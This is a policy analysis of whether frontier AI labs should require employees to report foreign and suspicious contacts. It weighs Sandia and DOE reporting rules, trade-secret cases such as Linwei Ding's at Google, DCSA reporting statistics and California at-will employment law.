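Sandia, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, uses all five triggers. Its list, *DOE and SNL Reporting Requirements of Security Interest* (revised June 2026), has 40 items for the general workforce and six for managers. Fifteen of the 40 apply even to staff who have no clearance and are not seeking one.

Sandia's main rule on relationships requires employees to report "substantive contact" with any foreign national, whether or not they hold a clearance. Sandia defines this as an enduring personal or professional relationship that involves emotional bonds or substantial sharing of information, including research information. The definition excludes family members but includes any association that involves sharing Sandia's own information.

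Other exemptions cover routine contacts. On private trips abroad, clearance holders must report unplanned interactions with foreign citizens, but not the usual dealings of a tourist. They need not report an American roommate who shares the apartment only for convenience, though they must report a foreign one after 30 days. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE & SNL Reporting Requirements of Security Interest FAQs* (2025) exempts a relative's trip abroad but requires staff to report an immediate family member who moves to a sensitive country.

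At the conference, the four co-authors and the friend would probably all count as substantive contacts, which would mean five reports. Clearance holders must also report attempts by anyone, including the media, to elicit protected information. The corresponding item for uncleared staff covers only requests from foreign nationals, so an uncleared employee would not have to report the American stranger under it, although another item, on security incidents, might apply. A lab that copied only the items for uncleared staff would have the same gap.

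Some items would also produce far more reports at an AI lab than would be useful. Uncleared staff at Sandia must report taking part in any online event with a foreign host. Under that rule, a researcher who watched a weekly seminar hosted by a university in Zurich would have to report about 50 events a year.

Sandia's rule on money would have the opposite problem. Clearance holders must report unusual gains of more than $10,000, but they don't have to add up smaller sums, and the FAQs don't treat pay from a part-time job as unusual. The rule is meant to identify unexplained wealth, and it might not have applied to the $7,000 to $10,000 that Moinian, the former Army pilot, took at his Hong Kong meeting. A lab that wants to learn of recruitment attempts should therefore ask employees to report the offer itself, however small the payment.

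### Hard cases

The table applies the five model rules to six people a researcher might know. In it, the parent is a retired Chinese citizen, the foreign lab is private and not on the company's list, and the rival's employee and the journalist are Americans.

| Contact | Nationality | Relationship | Affiliation | Money, gifts or jobs | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent in China | Yes | No | No | No | No |
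| French partner | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Recruiter who offers a job at a foreign lab | If known to be foreign | No | No | Yes | No |
| Open-source collaborator known only by username | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rival US company's employee who asks about an unreleased model | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Journalist who asks about an unreleased model | No | No | No | No | Yes, unless exempt |

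The family exemption protects privacy, but it leaves out the people through whom a foreign government can most easily put pressure on an employee. The Department of Energy's older guide exempted ordinary contact with relatives in sensitive countries but required staff to report signs that an intelligence service might pressure them. The conduct rule does much the same, since it covers a threat against a parent but not a weekly phone call.

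It is hard to decide when a researcher should report the relationship with the French partner. The Department of Energy did not require a report of a first date, even with someone from a sensitive country, but did require one once the relationship became enduring and the couple shared private information or formed an emotional bond. It also exempted relationships with foreign citizens who had permanent residence in the United States. A lab that copied this exemption would receive fewer reports, but employees would need to know their partners' immigration status.

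The recruiter may only be trying to hire a good researcher. The conduct rule would apply only if he asked for unpublished methods, perhaps as a test in a job interview. A lab that required reports of every foreign job offer would learn about this kind of interview sooner.

At first, none of the rules covers the open-source collaborator, even if the two have worked on the same code every day for two years. The Department of Energy counted online relationships if they were close and lasting enough, but an employee can't apply a test based on citizenship to someone known only by a username. A lab could extend the relationship rule to anyone whose identity the employee doesn't know, but it would then receive many reports about harmless volunteers. Without that change, the lab would learn about the collaborator only if he asked for something improper or offered to pay the employee.

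A researcher's old colleague or housemate might work for a rival American company. If he asks over dinner whether the lab's new model is any good, the conduct rule arguably requires the researcher to report him, because the answer is unpublished. A lab worried about foreign states probably doesn't want that report. It could limit the rule to questions about methods, weights and security arrangements, but the researcher would still have to report a friend who asked how the model was trained.

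Journalists ask about unpublished matters as part of their job, and some spies work as journalists, according to *Protect Your Research* (2023), an Australian booklet for researchers. But a lab that collected reports of press contacts would learn who talks to reporters, which could conflict with whistleblower protections. The lab could exempt contacts with journalists unless the journalists offered money or made threats.

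### Rules that are easy to follow and rules that are accurate

Objective triggers, such as a friend's foreign nationality or an offer of money, are easy to follow because an employee usually knows whether they apply. The lab can also explain them in a few lines. But they produce many reports about harmless people.

The conduct rule avoids most of those reports but relies on the judgment of the person a skilled recruiter is trying to mislead. Suppose the stranger at the conference never mentions training methods. He praises the researcher's talk, sends her a paper the next week and suggests that they write a survey article together. The conduct rule would not require her to report any of this. *Protect Your Research* cautions that such an approach may at first look like an ordinary request to collaborate. Training employees to recognize these approaches helps only to a limited extent. The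 Department of Energy, explaining its reporting requirements, observed that most people probably think they are very good at detecting such ploys.

A rule requiring researchers to report any offer of payment would help, because a researcher would have to report an offer even from someone she trusted. But that person might wait a year before offering anything.

The State Department once tried to catch such relationships earlier. Its *12 FAM 260 Counterintelligence* (2001) required employees to report anyone, of any nationality, who sought unauthorized access to sensitive information. They also had to report the first contact with a citizen of a high-threat country who tried to arrange regular meetings or seemed to want a close friendship. An employee can notice repeated lunch invitations without knowing the motive for them.

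A lab could drop the list of countries and ask employees about any new acquaintance who seeks repeated private meetings and shows interest in their work. This standard might have covered the woman who approached the Google engineer at the gym, if she had also asked about his job. But it would also cover many ordinary dates, so a lab would do better to invite these reports than to require them.

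## Whether a duty can catch insiders who choose not to report

A reporting rule depends on the employee to file the report, however the lab words it. An employee who has agreed to sell secrets won't report the buyer, because that would alert the security team to the relationship he needs to hide. If the rule also covers friends and co-authors, he can report all of them on time, leave out the buyer and look conscientious.

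Critics can add that such a rule might leave a lab worse off. Loyal staff would report their friends and relatives, while an insider selling secrets would report nothing. The security team would read those reports instead of studying the logs that might show him copying files. Managers who saw no alarming reports might conclude that nobody was selling anything.

The government's experience supports the critics. Moinian, the former Army pilot, did not report his contacts despite the penalties attached to his clearance. Pistillo and colleagues note that some insiders hid their actions for decades. They cite the FBI's account of Robert Hanssen, an FBI official with access to counterintelligence files.

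Supporters of a duty can accept all of this and still argue that the duty would help indirectly. Colleagues may report what an insider hides, and employees who are still loyal may report a recruiter before he draws them in. A lab that discovers a concealed contact can remove the employee's access without proving theft. The rule may also deter some people from accepting an offer. Court records from trade secret cases can partly test these claims, because they describe what engineers hid from their employers and how the employers found out.

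### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files on May 21, 2022. He pasted the contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. By May 2023, he had taken more than 1,000 files.

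About three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing, sent Ding several emails. According to the emails, Rongshu had offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. He spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, and was running it while still employed at Google. He never told Google about either company.

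In his employment contract with Google, Ding had already agreed not to do outside work that directly related to Google's business or conflicted with its interests. Google also told employees to report when they worked remotely from abroad, and it automatically limited the network access of anyone traveling to China. The indictment mentions no duty to report a job offer or a foreign business contact, but Ding could hardly have thought he was free to run a competing company.

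Google first caught Ding through its own monitoring in early December 2023, when it detected that he had uploaded more files, this time from China to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He signed an affidavit saying he had deleted everything, and he kept his access. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on December 26 he resigned.

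On December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security camera footage then showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work.

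A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. He wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding wanted to make money from the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

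On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reported nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

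A contact-reporting duty would probably not have stopped Ding. A rule on contacts with foreign governments would have applied too late, if at all. Rongshu was a start-up, and according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutors' evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onward, months after he had finished the main copying. A rule on foreign job offers would have covered Rongshu's offer, but Ding signed a false affidavit and presumably would not have reported the offer either.

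His months in China gave Google its best chance to learn more. If a manager had asked him on his return in March 2023 whether anyone there had offered him work, he would have had to admit it or tell a specific lie. A lie would have helped Google only once it had evidence to check his answer against.

Google could have found evidence against Ding without any reports from staff. Lyons was struck by how openly Ding pitched the stolen designs to Chinese investors. A lab that regularly searched the programs of Chinese start-up events for its employees' names might have found him within days of the conference. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went unnoticed for a year and a half. The case is a stronger argument for better monitoring than for a new reporting form.

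### Apple's car project and later cases

Lyons also told senators that Apple's self-driving car program had suffered three major thefts connected to China. In all three, the engineer had taken or applied for a job at another company, and Apple learned of it late.

Xiaolang Zhang returned from a trip to China in April 2018 and told his supervisor at Apple that he was resigning and planned to join Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker. The supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in security staff, who found that he had downloaded large amounts of material and taken hardware from a lab. He pleaded guilty in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 120 days in prison. If he had reported Xpeng's interest earlier, Apple could have limited his access before he copied anything, but he seems to have told his supervisor only when he had to.

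A colleague of Jizhong Chen, whom the FBI arrested in January 2019, saw him taking photographs in a restricted work area and told Apple security. Investigators then found confidential files on his personal devices and learned that he had applied for a job at a Chinese self-driving company. Most rules on job offers would not have applied to him, since he had only sent an application.

A duty might have mattered most for the third engineer, Weibao Wang. Prosecutors allege that he accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese self-driving company in November 2017 and stayed at Apple for more than four months without mentioning it. Apple reviewed his activity after he left and found he had opened large amounts of sensitive data in his last days there. He flew to China the night agents searched his home, so no court has tested the charges. If he had reported the offer in November, Apple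 could have closed his access months before those last days. But reporting it would have meant telling Apple he was leaving. A rule limited to organizations based abroad might also have exempted him, because the subsidiary was in the United States.

Engineers in other industries have hidden their plans more carefully. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at GE Power, encrypted turbine files and hid them inside other files while he launched businesses in China, according to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024). A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. An employee who hides files this carefully is unlikely to report the business partner who wants them.

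Chenguang Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, including some on sensors that detect missile launches. Prosecutors said that over eight years he had repeatedly applied to Chinese talent programs, which pay researchers abroad to bring their knowledge to China. A question about such programs would have been easy to understand and hard to answer with a vague half-truth. Asking it might have kept him away from the files if he had answered honestly or the company had been able to check his answer.

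In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential material while preparing to join OpenAI. A rule on foreign contacts would not have covered a job offer from another US company.

None of these cases clearly shows that a contact-reporting duty would have prevented a theft, but court records tend to leave out such evidence. If an engineer reports a suspicious offer and his lab warns him off, there is no crime to prosecute. The cases do show that thieves lie to their employers even when asked directly.

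### Reports from colleagues and from people who refuse

The Chen case is good evidence that colleagues can expose an insider. But Chen's colleague reported his use of a camera without needing to know anything about his contacts. Any sensible security policy would have staff report that behavior.

The same route can fail, as it did with Ding's colleague, who knew that Ding was away and that he wanted to hide it, and helped him by scanning his badge. A duty to report might have given the colleague an excuse to refuse, but scanning the badge already broke a more obvious rule. Zhisuan's employees, its investors and the members of its group chat must have known more, but they may all have been in China, outside any duty that Google could impose.

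A lab could require staff to report a colleague's undisclosed job at another AI company. Such a job is a fact that a colleague can know, and the rule would cover both Rongshu and Zhisuan. A broader duty to report colleagues who seem suspicious would mostly produce gossip, some of it about people only because they speak Chinese on the phone.

Employees who turn a recruiter down are a more promising source. Suppose a recruiter approaches five engineers, and one accepts and says nothing. If each of the other four has a 50 percent chance of reporting, the lab has about a 94 percent chance of hearing from at least one of them. At a 10 percent reporting rate, the chance is about 34 percent. A single report gives the lab a name, an email address or a company to search for in its own systems, which could lead it to the engineer who accepted. This is the main way a duty could expose someone who never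 reports.

A reporting duty can catch insiders who choose not to report only when a recruiter approaches several people and leaves a trace that connects them. Ding's case doesn't fit this pattern well. He began copying files before the emails that prosecutors cite, although Reuters reports that prosecutors say a Chinese company was courting him when the thefts began. He also founded Zhisuan himself, so nobody had to recruit him for it.

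A duty could also prompt a person to report before he has decided to steal. An engineer who reports a consultant's first friendly message has done nothing wrong yet, and the lab can tell him what such messages often lead to. This should help most against recruiters who begin with small, harmless tasks. It would help less with the Apple engineers, who had moved toward ordinary jobs at real companies and probably saw nothing in the offers worth reporting.

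### Removing access because of a hidden contact

Theft is often hard to prove quickly. On December 8, 2023, Google knew about a suspicious upload, but the employee had an explanation for it, and Google left his access in place for another three weeks. An employer in that position could more easily establish whether the employee had concealed a contact he had a duty to report.

Google acted the same day it learned about Zhisuan, relying on its ban on conflicting outside work rather than on any duty to report contacts. For hidden jobs, most labs can therefore get the same result from an ordinary clause in the employment contract, and American employers can usually dismiss staff without proving theft.

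A contact-reporting duty adds more when the contact has not yet become a job. An engineer might exchange months of messages with a foreign official about his future, as prosecutors say happened at OpenAI, or accept one payment for a short paper. Neither is necessarily an obvious conflict with his work. If the lab had clearly asked him to report such contacts and he had not, it would have a reason to suspend his access while it investigated.

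To catch an insider who chose not to report a contact, the lab would still have to discover the contact in some other way, for example from a colleague who turned down an approach, the FBI or a search of a work device. It would also need a rule precise enough to show that the insider had broken it. An engineer who failed to report a foreign company's written offer of money has clearly broken a rule on reporting offers, but one accused of not reporting a "suspicious" conversation can say that it did not seem suspicious to him, and he may be telling the truth.

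### Deterrence

Dismissal is the strongest threat a lab can make on its own, but it is a weak one to someone who is about to leave. In these cases, Ding had a one-way ticket, Wang had accepted another post and Zhang was resigning.

Criminal penalties are heavier, but Lyons doubts that they deter many people either. He told senators that the Justice Department brings only 10 to 20 economic espionage cases a year, though he believes there are thousands of incidents. Sentences vary widely. Ding faced up to 10 years on each theft count and received less than one year in total, while Gong received 46 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area man sentenced to nearly 4 years in prison*. Rongshu had offered Ding about $178,000 a year, plus a bonus and stock.

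A reporting duty is more likely to influence someone who likes his job and has not made up his mind. He may be willing to answer a consultant's questions for $500 if nobody asks about it, but unwilling if he would have to conceal the payment on a form. Nobody knows how many such people there are, because an employee who quietly declines an offer leaves no record.

The rule's deterrent effect would also depend on whether an insider expects the lab to check. Checks are patchy even in the government's system, which has far more power to investigate than a lab does. The Government Accountability Office found that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out less than 40 percent of its required inspections of contractors' facilities.

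### What the government's reporting figures count

DCSA publishes the closest thing to a national count of suspicious contacts. According to figures that IANS cites, the agency received 22,000 reports in fiscal 2025 and identified 2,900 incidents, equal to about 13 percent of the reports. The year before, it received 32,000 reports and identified 2,700 incidents, equal to about 8 percent.

The incidents behind these percentages are attempts by outsiders to get something, so the percentages do not measure how many insiders the reports exposed. In describing the methods foreign entities use, DCSA attributes 28 percent to résumé submissions, 21 percent to approaches to experts, such as offers of paid consulting, and 16 percent to the use of business relationships. An engineer who reports a consulting offer and ignores it may help DCSA identify an incident even if there is no insider. DCSA counts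 insider threat reports separately. In a fact sheet, DCSA (2025) listed more than 4,600 of those a year beside more than 32,600 suspicious-contact reports, though even the smaller figure counts reports rather than proven insiders.

The percentages are also an unreliable measure of how many reports were useful. Three employees may report the same fake consultancy, and DCSA may treat it as one incident. DCSA officials have also used other definitions, which give different results. David Cattler, the agency's director, said that 3,000 to 4,000 of the 32,000 reports in one year were serious (9 to 13 percent), according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). In Air University's *Agency protects DOD classified work from adversaries*, another official cited 4,000 or 5,000 "credible reports of enemy activity" from 30,000 contacts (13 to 17 percent).

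The rise from 8 to 13 percent doesn't show that reporting improved, either. Incidents increased by about 7 percent while reports fell by about 31 percent, so most of the change came from the drop in reports. Contractors may have stopped reporting trivial contacts, or missed more of the serious ones. To know how well the duty works against insiders, DCSA would need to know how many insiders there were and how many it found because of a report. The number of insiders is unknown for both defense contractors and AI labs.

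### How many reports would be useful

A lab's own reports would probably be less useful than DCSA's if the lab asked about ordinary foreign ties. Real approaches are rare compared with harmless contacts, so a rule that covers both will mostly produce reports of harmless ones.

Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, and a broad rule on foreign contacts leads each of them to file 20 reports a year, or 60,000 in total. If outsiders make 30 real attempts to recruit its staff that year, and employees report 60 percent of them, then 18 of the 60,000 reports describe a real attempt, or about 1 in 3,300.

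Now suppose a narrow rule covers only approaches, and only the 300 employees with the most sensitive access. Each files one report a year, and outsiders make 20 real attempts on this group. At the same reporting rate, 12 of the 300 reports are useful, or 1 in 25. The table also includes a rule that covers approaches to all 3,000 employees, again with one report each.

| Rule | Reports a year | Real attempts reported | Useful share | Reading time at ten minutes a report |
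|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts, all staff | 60,000 | 18 of 30 | 1 in 3,333 | 10,000 hours |
| Approaches only, all staff | 3,000 | 18 of 30 | 1 in 167 | 500 hours |
| Approaches only, 300 staff | 300 | 12 of 20 | 1 in 25 | 50 hours |

All of these numbers are assumptions, but the comparison holds across a wide range of values. If employees reported only 30 percent of real attempts, every useful share in the table would halve, and the relative gaps between the rules would stay the same. Most of the improvement comes from dropping ordinary contacts. Narrowing the rule to 300 people saves another 450 hours but misses six more real attempts, which many labs would consider a poor trade.

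Even with good screening, most of the contacts flagged under the broad rule would be harmless. Suppose the security team correctly flags 90 percent of the real attempts it reads about and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the harmless contacts. Under the broad rule, it would flag about 16 real attempts and 600 harmless contacts, and would have to investigate all of them to find the real attempts. Under the narrow rule, it would flag about 11 real attempts and three harmless contacts.

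Insiders who stay silent add nothing to any row of the table. If three employees were already selling secrets, the lab would receive the same 18 or 12 useful reports, all from people who had told the truth. Those reports could help the lab find the three only if one happened to name the same recruiter.

The broad rule would also make an unreported contact weaker evidence of wrongdoing. If employees forgot one contact for every 20 they reported, the lab would have 3,000 omissions a year under the broad rule and 15 under the narrow one. A manager who found one of the 3,000 would have little reason to suspect anything worse than forgetfulness. An unreported offer of money from a foreign company would deserve a serious conversation with the employee, and probably a check of their access logs beforehand.

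## How a private lab could enforce the duty under at-will employment

If a lab discovers that an employee hid a foreign company's offer of money, it can usually dismiss him the same day. In California, home to most frontier labs, *Section 2922* of the California Labor Code (2024) lets either side end a job with no fixed term at will by notifying the other. Every US state except Montana presumes employment is at will, according to NCSL's *The At-Will Presumption*. Most other countries require employers to have cause for dismissal, so a lab would probably need a different procedure for staff in London or Tokyo.

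At-will employment strongly favors employers. In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), the California Supreme Court wrote that an at-will employer may act "peremptorily, arbitrarily, or inconsistently" when it dismisses employees.

### Exceptions to the at-will rule

An employer still may not dismiss someone for a discriminatory reason, or for something the law protects, such as reporting a crime to the authorities or joining colleagues in complaining about working conditions. Public policy also forbids dismissing people for refusing to break the law. The California Supreme Court's *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988) reviews earlier cases in which one worker said he was fired for refusing to lie to a legislative committee, and another for refusing to fix prices.

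The public-policy exception gives little protection to an employee fired for telling an employer something unwelcome. Daniel Foley, a branch manager, told a vice president that the FBI was investigating Foley's new supervisor for embezzling from a former employer. The vice president told him to forget it, and the company fired him about two months later. When Foley sued, the court assumed his account was true but found no breach of public policy, because his duty to inform management served only the company's private interest.

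Under at-will employment, a lab could probably dismiss a researcher over a foreign relationship she had just reported, provided it did not discriminate. Whistleblower law might protect a report of a suspected crime, but having a foreign fiancé is not a crime. To get honest reports, a lab would therefore have to promise not to dismiss employees merely for the contacts they disclose.

A written promise of this kind can bind the employer. Bechtel's personnel policy said the company could dismiss staff at its option, but it also promised poor performers a warning and a chance to improve. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could treat the specific promises as part of the employment contract despite the general disclaimer. It also noted that most California decisions give priority to an at-will clause the employee has signed, even if the employer's conduct implied otherwise. An employee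 who wants to rely on a lab's promise should therefore ask for it in the same signed agreement as the at-will clause.

### Refusing to answer and lying

A California employer can dismiss an employee for lying to its investigators, even if they clear him of the original accusation. Applied Signal Technology hired an outside lawyer to investigate a complaint that a manager, John McGrory, had discriminated against a subordinate. The lawyer cleared him of discrimination but found that he had made jokes about race and sex and had been uncooperative and untruthful, according to Primerus' *Discrimination Claims Made at the Workplace*. The company dismissed him, and he sued. The law firm Proskauer's summary, *McGrory v. Applied Signal Tech., Inc* (2013), reports that the Court of Appeal ruled for the company and held that neither state nor federal law protects deception or a refusal to cooperate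 in an internal investigation.

A lab could therefore dismiss an at-will employee who lied about a contact or refused to answer a lawful question about one. But McGrory's employer was investigating a specific complaint, so his case would give less support to a lab that asked all its staff about their friends every year. An employee might also have a right to refuse some of those questions.

McGrory also sued over what the company told his coworkers about his dismissal. According to Midpage, the court held that a conditional privilege protected those statements because the company and the coworkers had a common interest in the subject and he had no evidence of malice. A lab would have similar protection if it told a team, honestly and without spite, why a colleague had left. Warning the team about the recruiter without naming the colleague would be safer still.

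Some employees, particularly executives, negotiate contracts that allow dismissal only for good cause. Even then, the lab would not have to prove that the employee hid a contact. Under a 1998 California Supreme Court decision, a jury asks whether the employer made its decision honestly, after an appropriate investigation, and for reasons that were neither arbitrary nor a pretext. If so, the employer wins even if the misconduct never happened, as CalChamber's *Investigating Employees* explains. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* says that an appropriate investigation typically includes private interviews with witnesses, adequate records and a chance for the accused to respond.

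### Two dismissals over private relationships

Virginia Rulon-Miller managed a sales team at IBM and was dating Matt Blum, who had left IBM for a competitor, QYX. IBM knew about the relationship when it promoted her in 1978. A week after giving her a $4,000 raise in 1979, her manager called the relationship a conflict of interest and gave her up to a week to choose between Blum and her job. The next day he told her, "I'm making the decision for you," and removed her. A jury awarded her $100,000 in compensation and $200,000 in punitive damages, and the California Court of Appeal upheld both awards in *Rulon-Miller v. IBM Corp.* in 1984.

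In *Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance Corp* (2003), the California Court of Appeal rejected a dismissed manager's claim that the company had invaded his privacy. Robert Barbee, the national sales manager, was dating a member of his sales force. Company policy required supervisors to tell management about such relationships. The chief executive warned him that dating within the company was a bad idea, and managers later told him that either he ended the relationship or one of the couple had to resign. He let them believe he would end it, then took her to a basketball tournament, and the company dismissed him.

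The companies' written policies largely explain the different results. IBM had told its managers in a memo that off-duty behavior mattered only if it affected someone's work or seriously damaged the company's reputation. Rulon-Miller's manager admitted that no rule required staff to drop friends who joined competitors, and Blum still played on an IBM softball team. Household had a written disclosure rule and had warned Barbee personally, so he could not reasonably expect privacy.

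The two relationships also affected the business differently. Rulon-Miller sold typewriters and knew nothing that would have helped QYX, while Barbee had power over his girlfriend's career. The jury in the IBM case could consider whether Rulon-Miller held a sensitive position and whether her relationship endangered the company's legitimate interests. A researcher who knows a lab's training methods would have a much weaker case than she did on both points.

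*Rulon-Miller* poses less risk to employers today because the California Supreme Court, in *Guz*, rejected the suggestion in that case that a general duty of fairness limits dismissals beyond what the contract provides. A similar employee would now have to show that the privacy memo was part of her contract, and she could recover only contract damages for its breach. The punitive award in *Rulon-Miller* rested on a separate claim for emotional distress, based on the manager's humiliating treatment of the employee, and the court did not address that claim in *Guz*.

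But *Barbee* does not let a lab ask about every relationship. The court relied partly on widely accepted objections to bosses dating subordinates, and few people would object in the same way to a researcher marrying a French teacher. The case best supports a written rule that staff have seen and that clearly relates to their jobs, such as a rule on offers of money for unpublished methods.

### Comparing the sanctions

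The table compares a lab's sanctions with the government's two main sanctions against clearance holders. Unvested equity means shares that employees will own only if they stay for a set period.

| Sanction | What the employee may lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A clean record | The employee keeps the same access |
| Loss of access | Interesting work, perhaps a project | The employee still remembers the methods |
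| Dismissal | Pay until the next job | A rival may hire the employee within weeks |
| Loss of unvested equity | Shares that would have vested later | A rival can offer shares of its own |
| Civil claim | Legal fees and possibly damages | The lab must prove its case and its losses |
| Loss of clearance (government) | Every job that requires a clearance | The employee can take other work |
| Prosecution for lying (government) | Up to five years of freedom | Prosecutors must prove a knowing lie |

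Dismissal is a weak threat to someone rivals want to hire. Suppose a researcher earns $1.2 million a year and has $3 million in unvested shares. If a rival hires her within a month and replaces the shares, dismissal costs her a month's pay, about $100,000. If the lab discovers only one in ten hidden contacts, her expected loss from hiding one is about $10,000. Moinian, the former Army pilot, took roughly that much at a single meeting in Hong Kong. A payroll clerk who earns $96,000 and needs six months to find another job would lose half a year's pay, or $48,000. The same rule would deter the clerk more than the researcher, even though the researcher knows far more that a foreign government wants.

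The unvested shares add to the researcher's loss only if the rival doesn't replace them, in which case her loss rises to $3.1 million and her expected loss to $310,000. The usual terms cancel unvested shares when an employee leaves, so the lab may not need a separate penalty. But in *Guz*, the California Supreme Court left room for a claim that an employer used dismissal as a pretext to cheat a worker out of pay already earned. Unvested shares are harder to describe as earned, but a lab that dismissed someone the day before a large grant vested should expect a lawsuit.

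A civil claim would rarely be worth bringing over an unreported contact alone, because a contact that led to nothing caused the lab no loss. If the employee also took secrets, the lab could sue for theft. Lyons calls civil remedies "practically useless" against Chinese state-backed companies, since the lab can't get evidence from China or collect from a company with no American assets. An employee with assets in the United States is easier to sue, but could never repay the value of a frontier model.

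Losing a clearance hurts a person's prospects with other employers, and labs could try to imitate this by telling each other whom they had dismissed. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second among all AI security priorities. Sharing the name of a fake recruiter would fit that priority well. But a shared list of dismissed employees would be a private blacklist. The people on it would not have the chance to respond that clearance applicants have, and one lab's mistake could end someone's career.

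### Why loss of access may work better

A lab can suspend access within minutes and restore it a week later if the employee has a good explanation. It can therefore suspend access on much weaker evidence than it would want for a dismissal. Google did not suspend Ding's access when it detected his upload from China.

Suspension also keeps the employee in contact with the lab. The security team can ask him who approached him and what they wanted, and he has a reason to answer because he wants his project back. A dismissed employee has little reason to talk. He also takes the methods he knows into the job market, where the foreign company that approached him may try to hire him.

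Suspending a researcher's access takes away her work on a particular model with particular colleagues, which a rival's offer can't immediately replace. But if the suspension lasts for months, she will probably leave anyway. Suspension also doesn't protect methods she already knows, so its main value for algorithmic secrets is that it stops her from learning new ones.

A lab could not avoid legal challenges by suspending people instead of dismissing them. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal USA* (2005), the California Supreme Court held that an employee can challenge an employer's action as retaliation if it materially affects the terms of employment. A three-day paid suspension might not meet that test, but barring a researcher from the lab's models for six months probably would, because she could hardly do her job without them. IBM argued that it had only transferred Rulon-Miller, and it lost.

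### Limits on what a lab can check

A lab can question its staff and search its own systems, but it can't make anyone outside the company answer. If an engineer says a foreign firm never paid him, the lab can't demand his bank records or question the firm's director. It could ask a court for such evidence only after filing a lawsuit, and a California court would have little power over a witness in Shenzhen.

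A lab will often have to choose between an employee's denial and an anonymous tip. Lyons told senators that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a program tied to the Chinese military. That slightly overstates the problem, since programs sometimes publish their members' names and colleagues sometimes reveal what they know.

If a lab dismissed a well-liked engineer over a tip that proved false, it might win in court, because the law tolerates honest mistakes in that situation. But its staff might be less forgiving and file fewer reports the next year. The lab could reduce this risk by dismissing employees only for contacts it can document, such as a written offer or a payment, and by suspending their access in doubtful cases.

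### Executives and junior staff

The at-will rule alone would not stop a lab from dismissing a junior engineer for something it tolerates in an executive. But the engineer could use the difference in treatment as evidence that the lab's stated reason was false and its real reason illegal, such as bias against people from her country. IBM's explanation was hard to believe partly because the company had promoted Rulon-Miller while knowing about the relationship.

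Executives are also harder to punish. Many have contracts that require good cause to fire them, and their managers may depend on them. If a vice president failed to report a paid trip to Riyadh and received only a private warning, the engineers who heard about it would conclude that the lab did not take the rule seriously. A lab could require the same first step in every case, such as immediately suspending sensitive access, and have the board decide cases involving senior executives.

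### Whether companies lack a "hook"

Lyons told senators that his proposal to make it a crime to take money from designated talent programs would give companies the "hook" they need to dismiss employees who belong to those programs.

An at-will employer can dismiss someone who has committed no crime, though. If a California lab learned that a researcher was drawing a salary from a Chinese university, it could dismiss him for it the same day, and a rule against undisclosed outside work would make the reason clear. Lyons's argument is therefore mostly wrong about what the law allows labs in California to do.

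His argument about the risk of being sued is better. CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* cautions that at-will status alone does not protect employers against most wrongful-termination suits or charges of discrimination and retaliation. A lab that dismissed a Chinese-born researcher over a talent program would want to show that the researcher's birthplace was not the reason. A government list of banned programs would help, because the lab would not have chosen the programs itself. A contact-reporting rule would also help somewhat if the researcher had hidden the payments and the lab had punished other employees for hiding theirs.

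Lyons's proposal could help more with uncovering payments than with justifying dismissals. If taking these payments were a crime, the FBI could investigate and seek bank records that a lab can't obtain.

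## Limits in US labor and privacy law

At-will employment lets a lab dismiss someone for breaking a reporting rule, but the rule itself must be lawful. Federal labor law restricts rules that could discourage staff from organizing. California law also limits what an employer may ask about employees' private lives, how it may check the answers and what it may do with them.

### Who federal labor law protects

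Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to form unions and to take part in "other concerted activities" for their mutual aid or protection. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, protects private-sector employees who act together "with or without a union", according to its *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules*. In 1962, for example, the US Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing machine shop.

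At a lab, section 7 would protect researchers who compare their pay or jointly complain about their hours. It would also protect a group that signed a letter against a new contact-reporting rule, although the lab could still discipline them for breaking the rule if it was lawful. Section 7 usually doesn't protect a researcher who complains only about her own situation.

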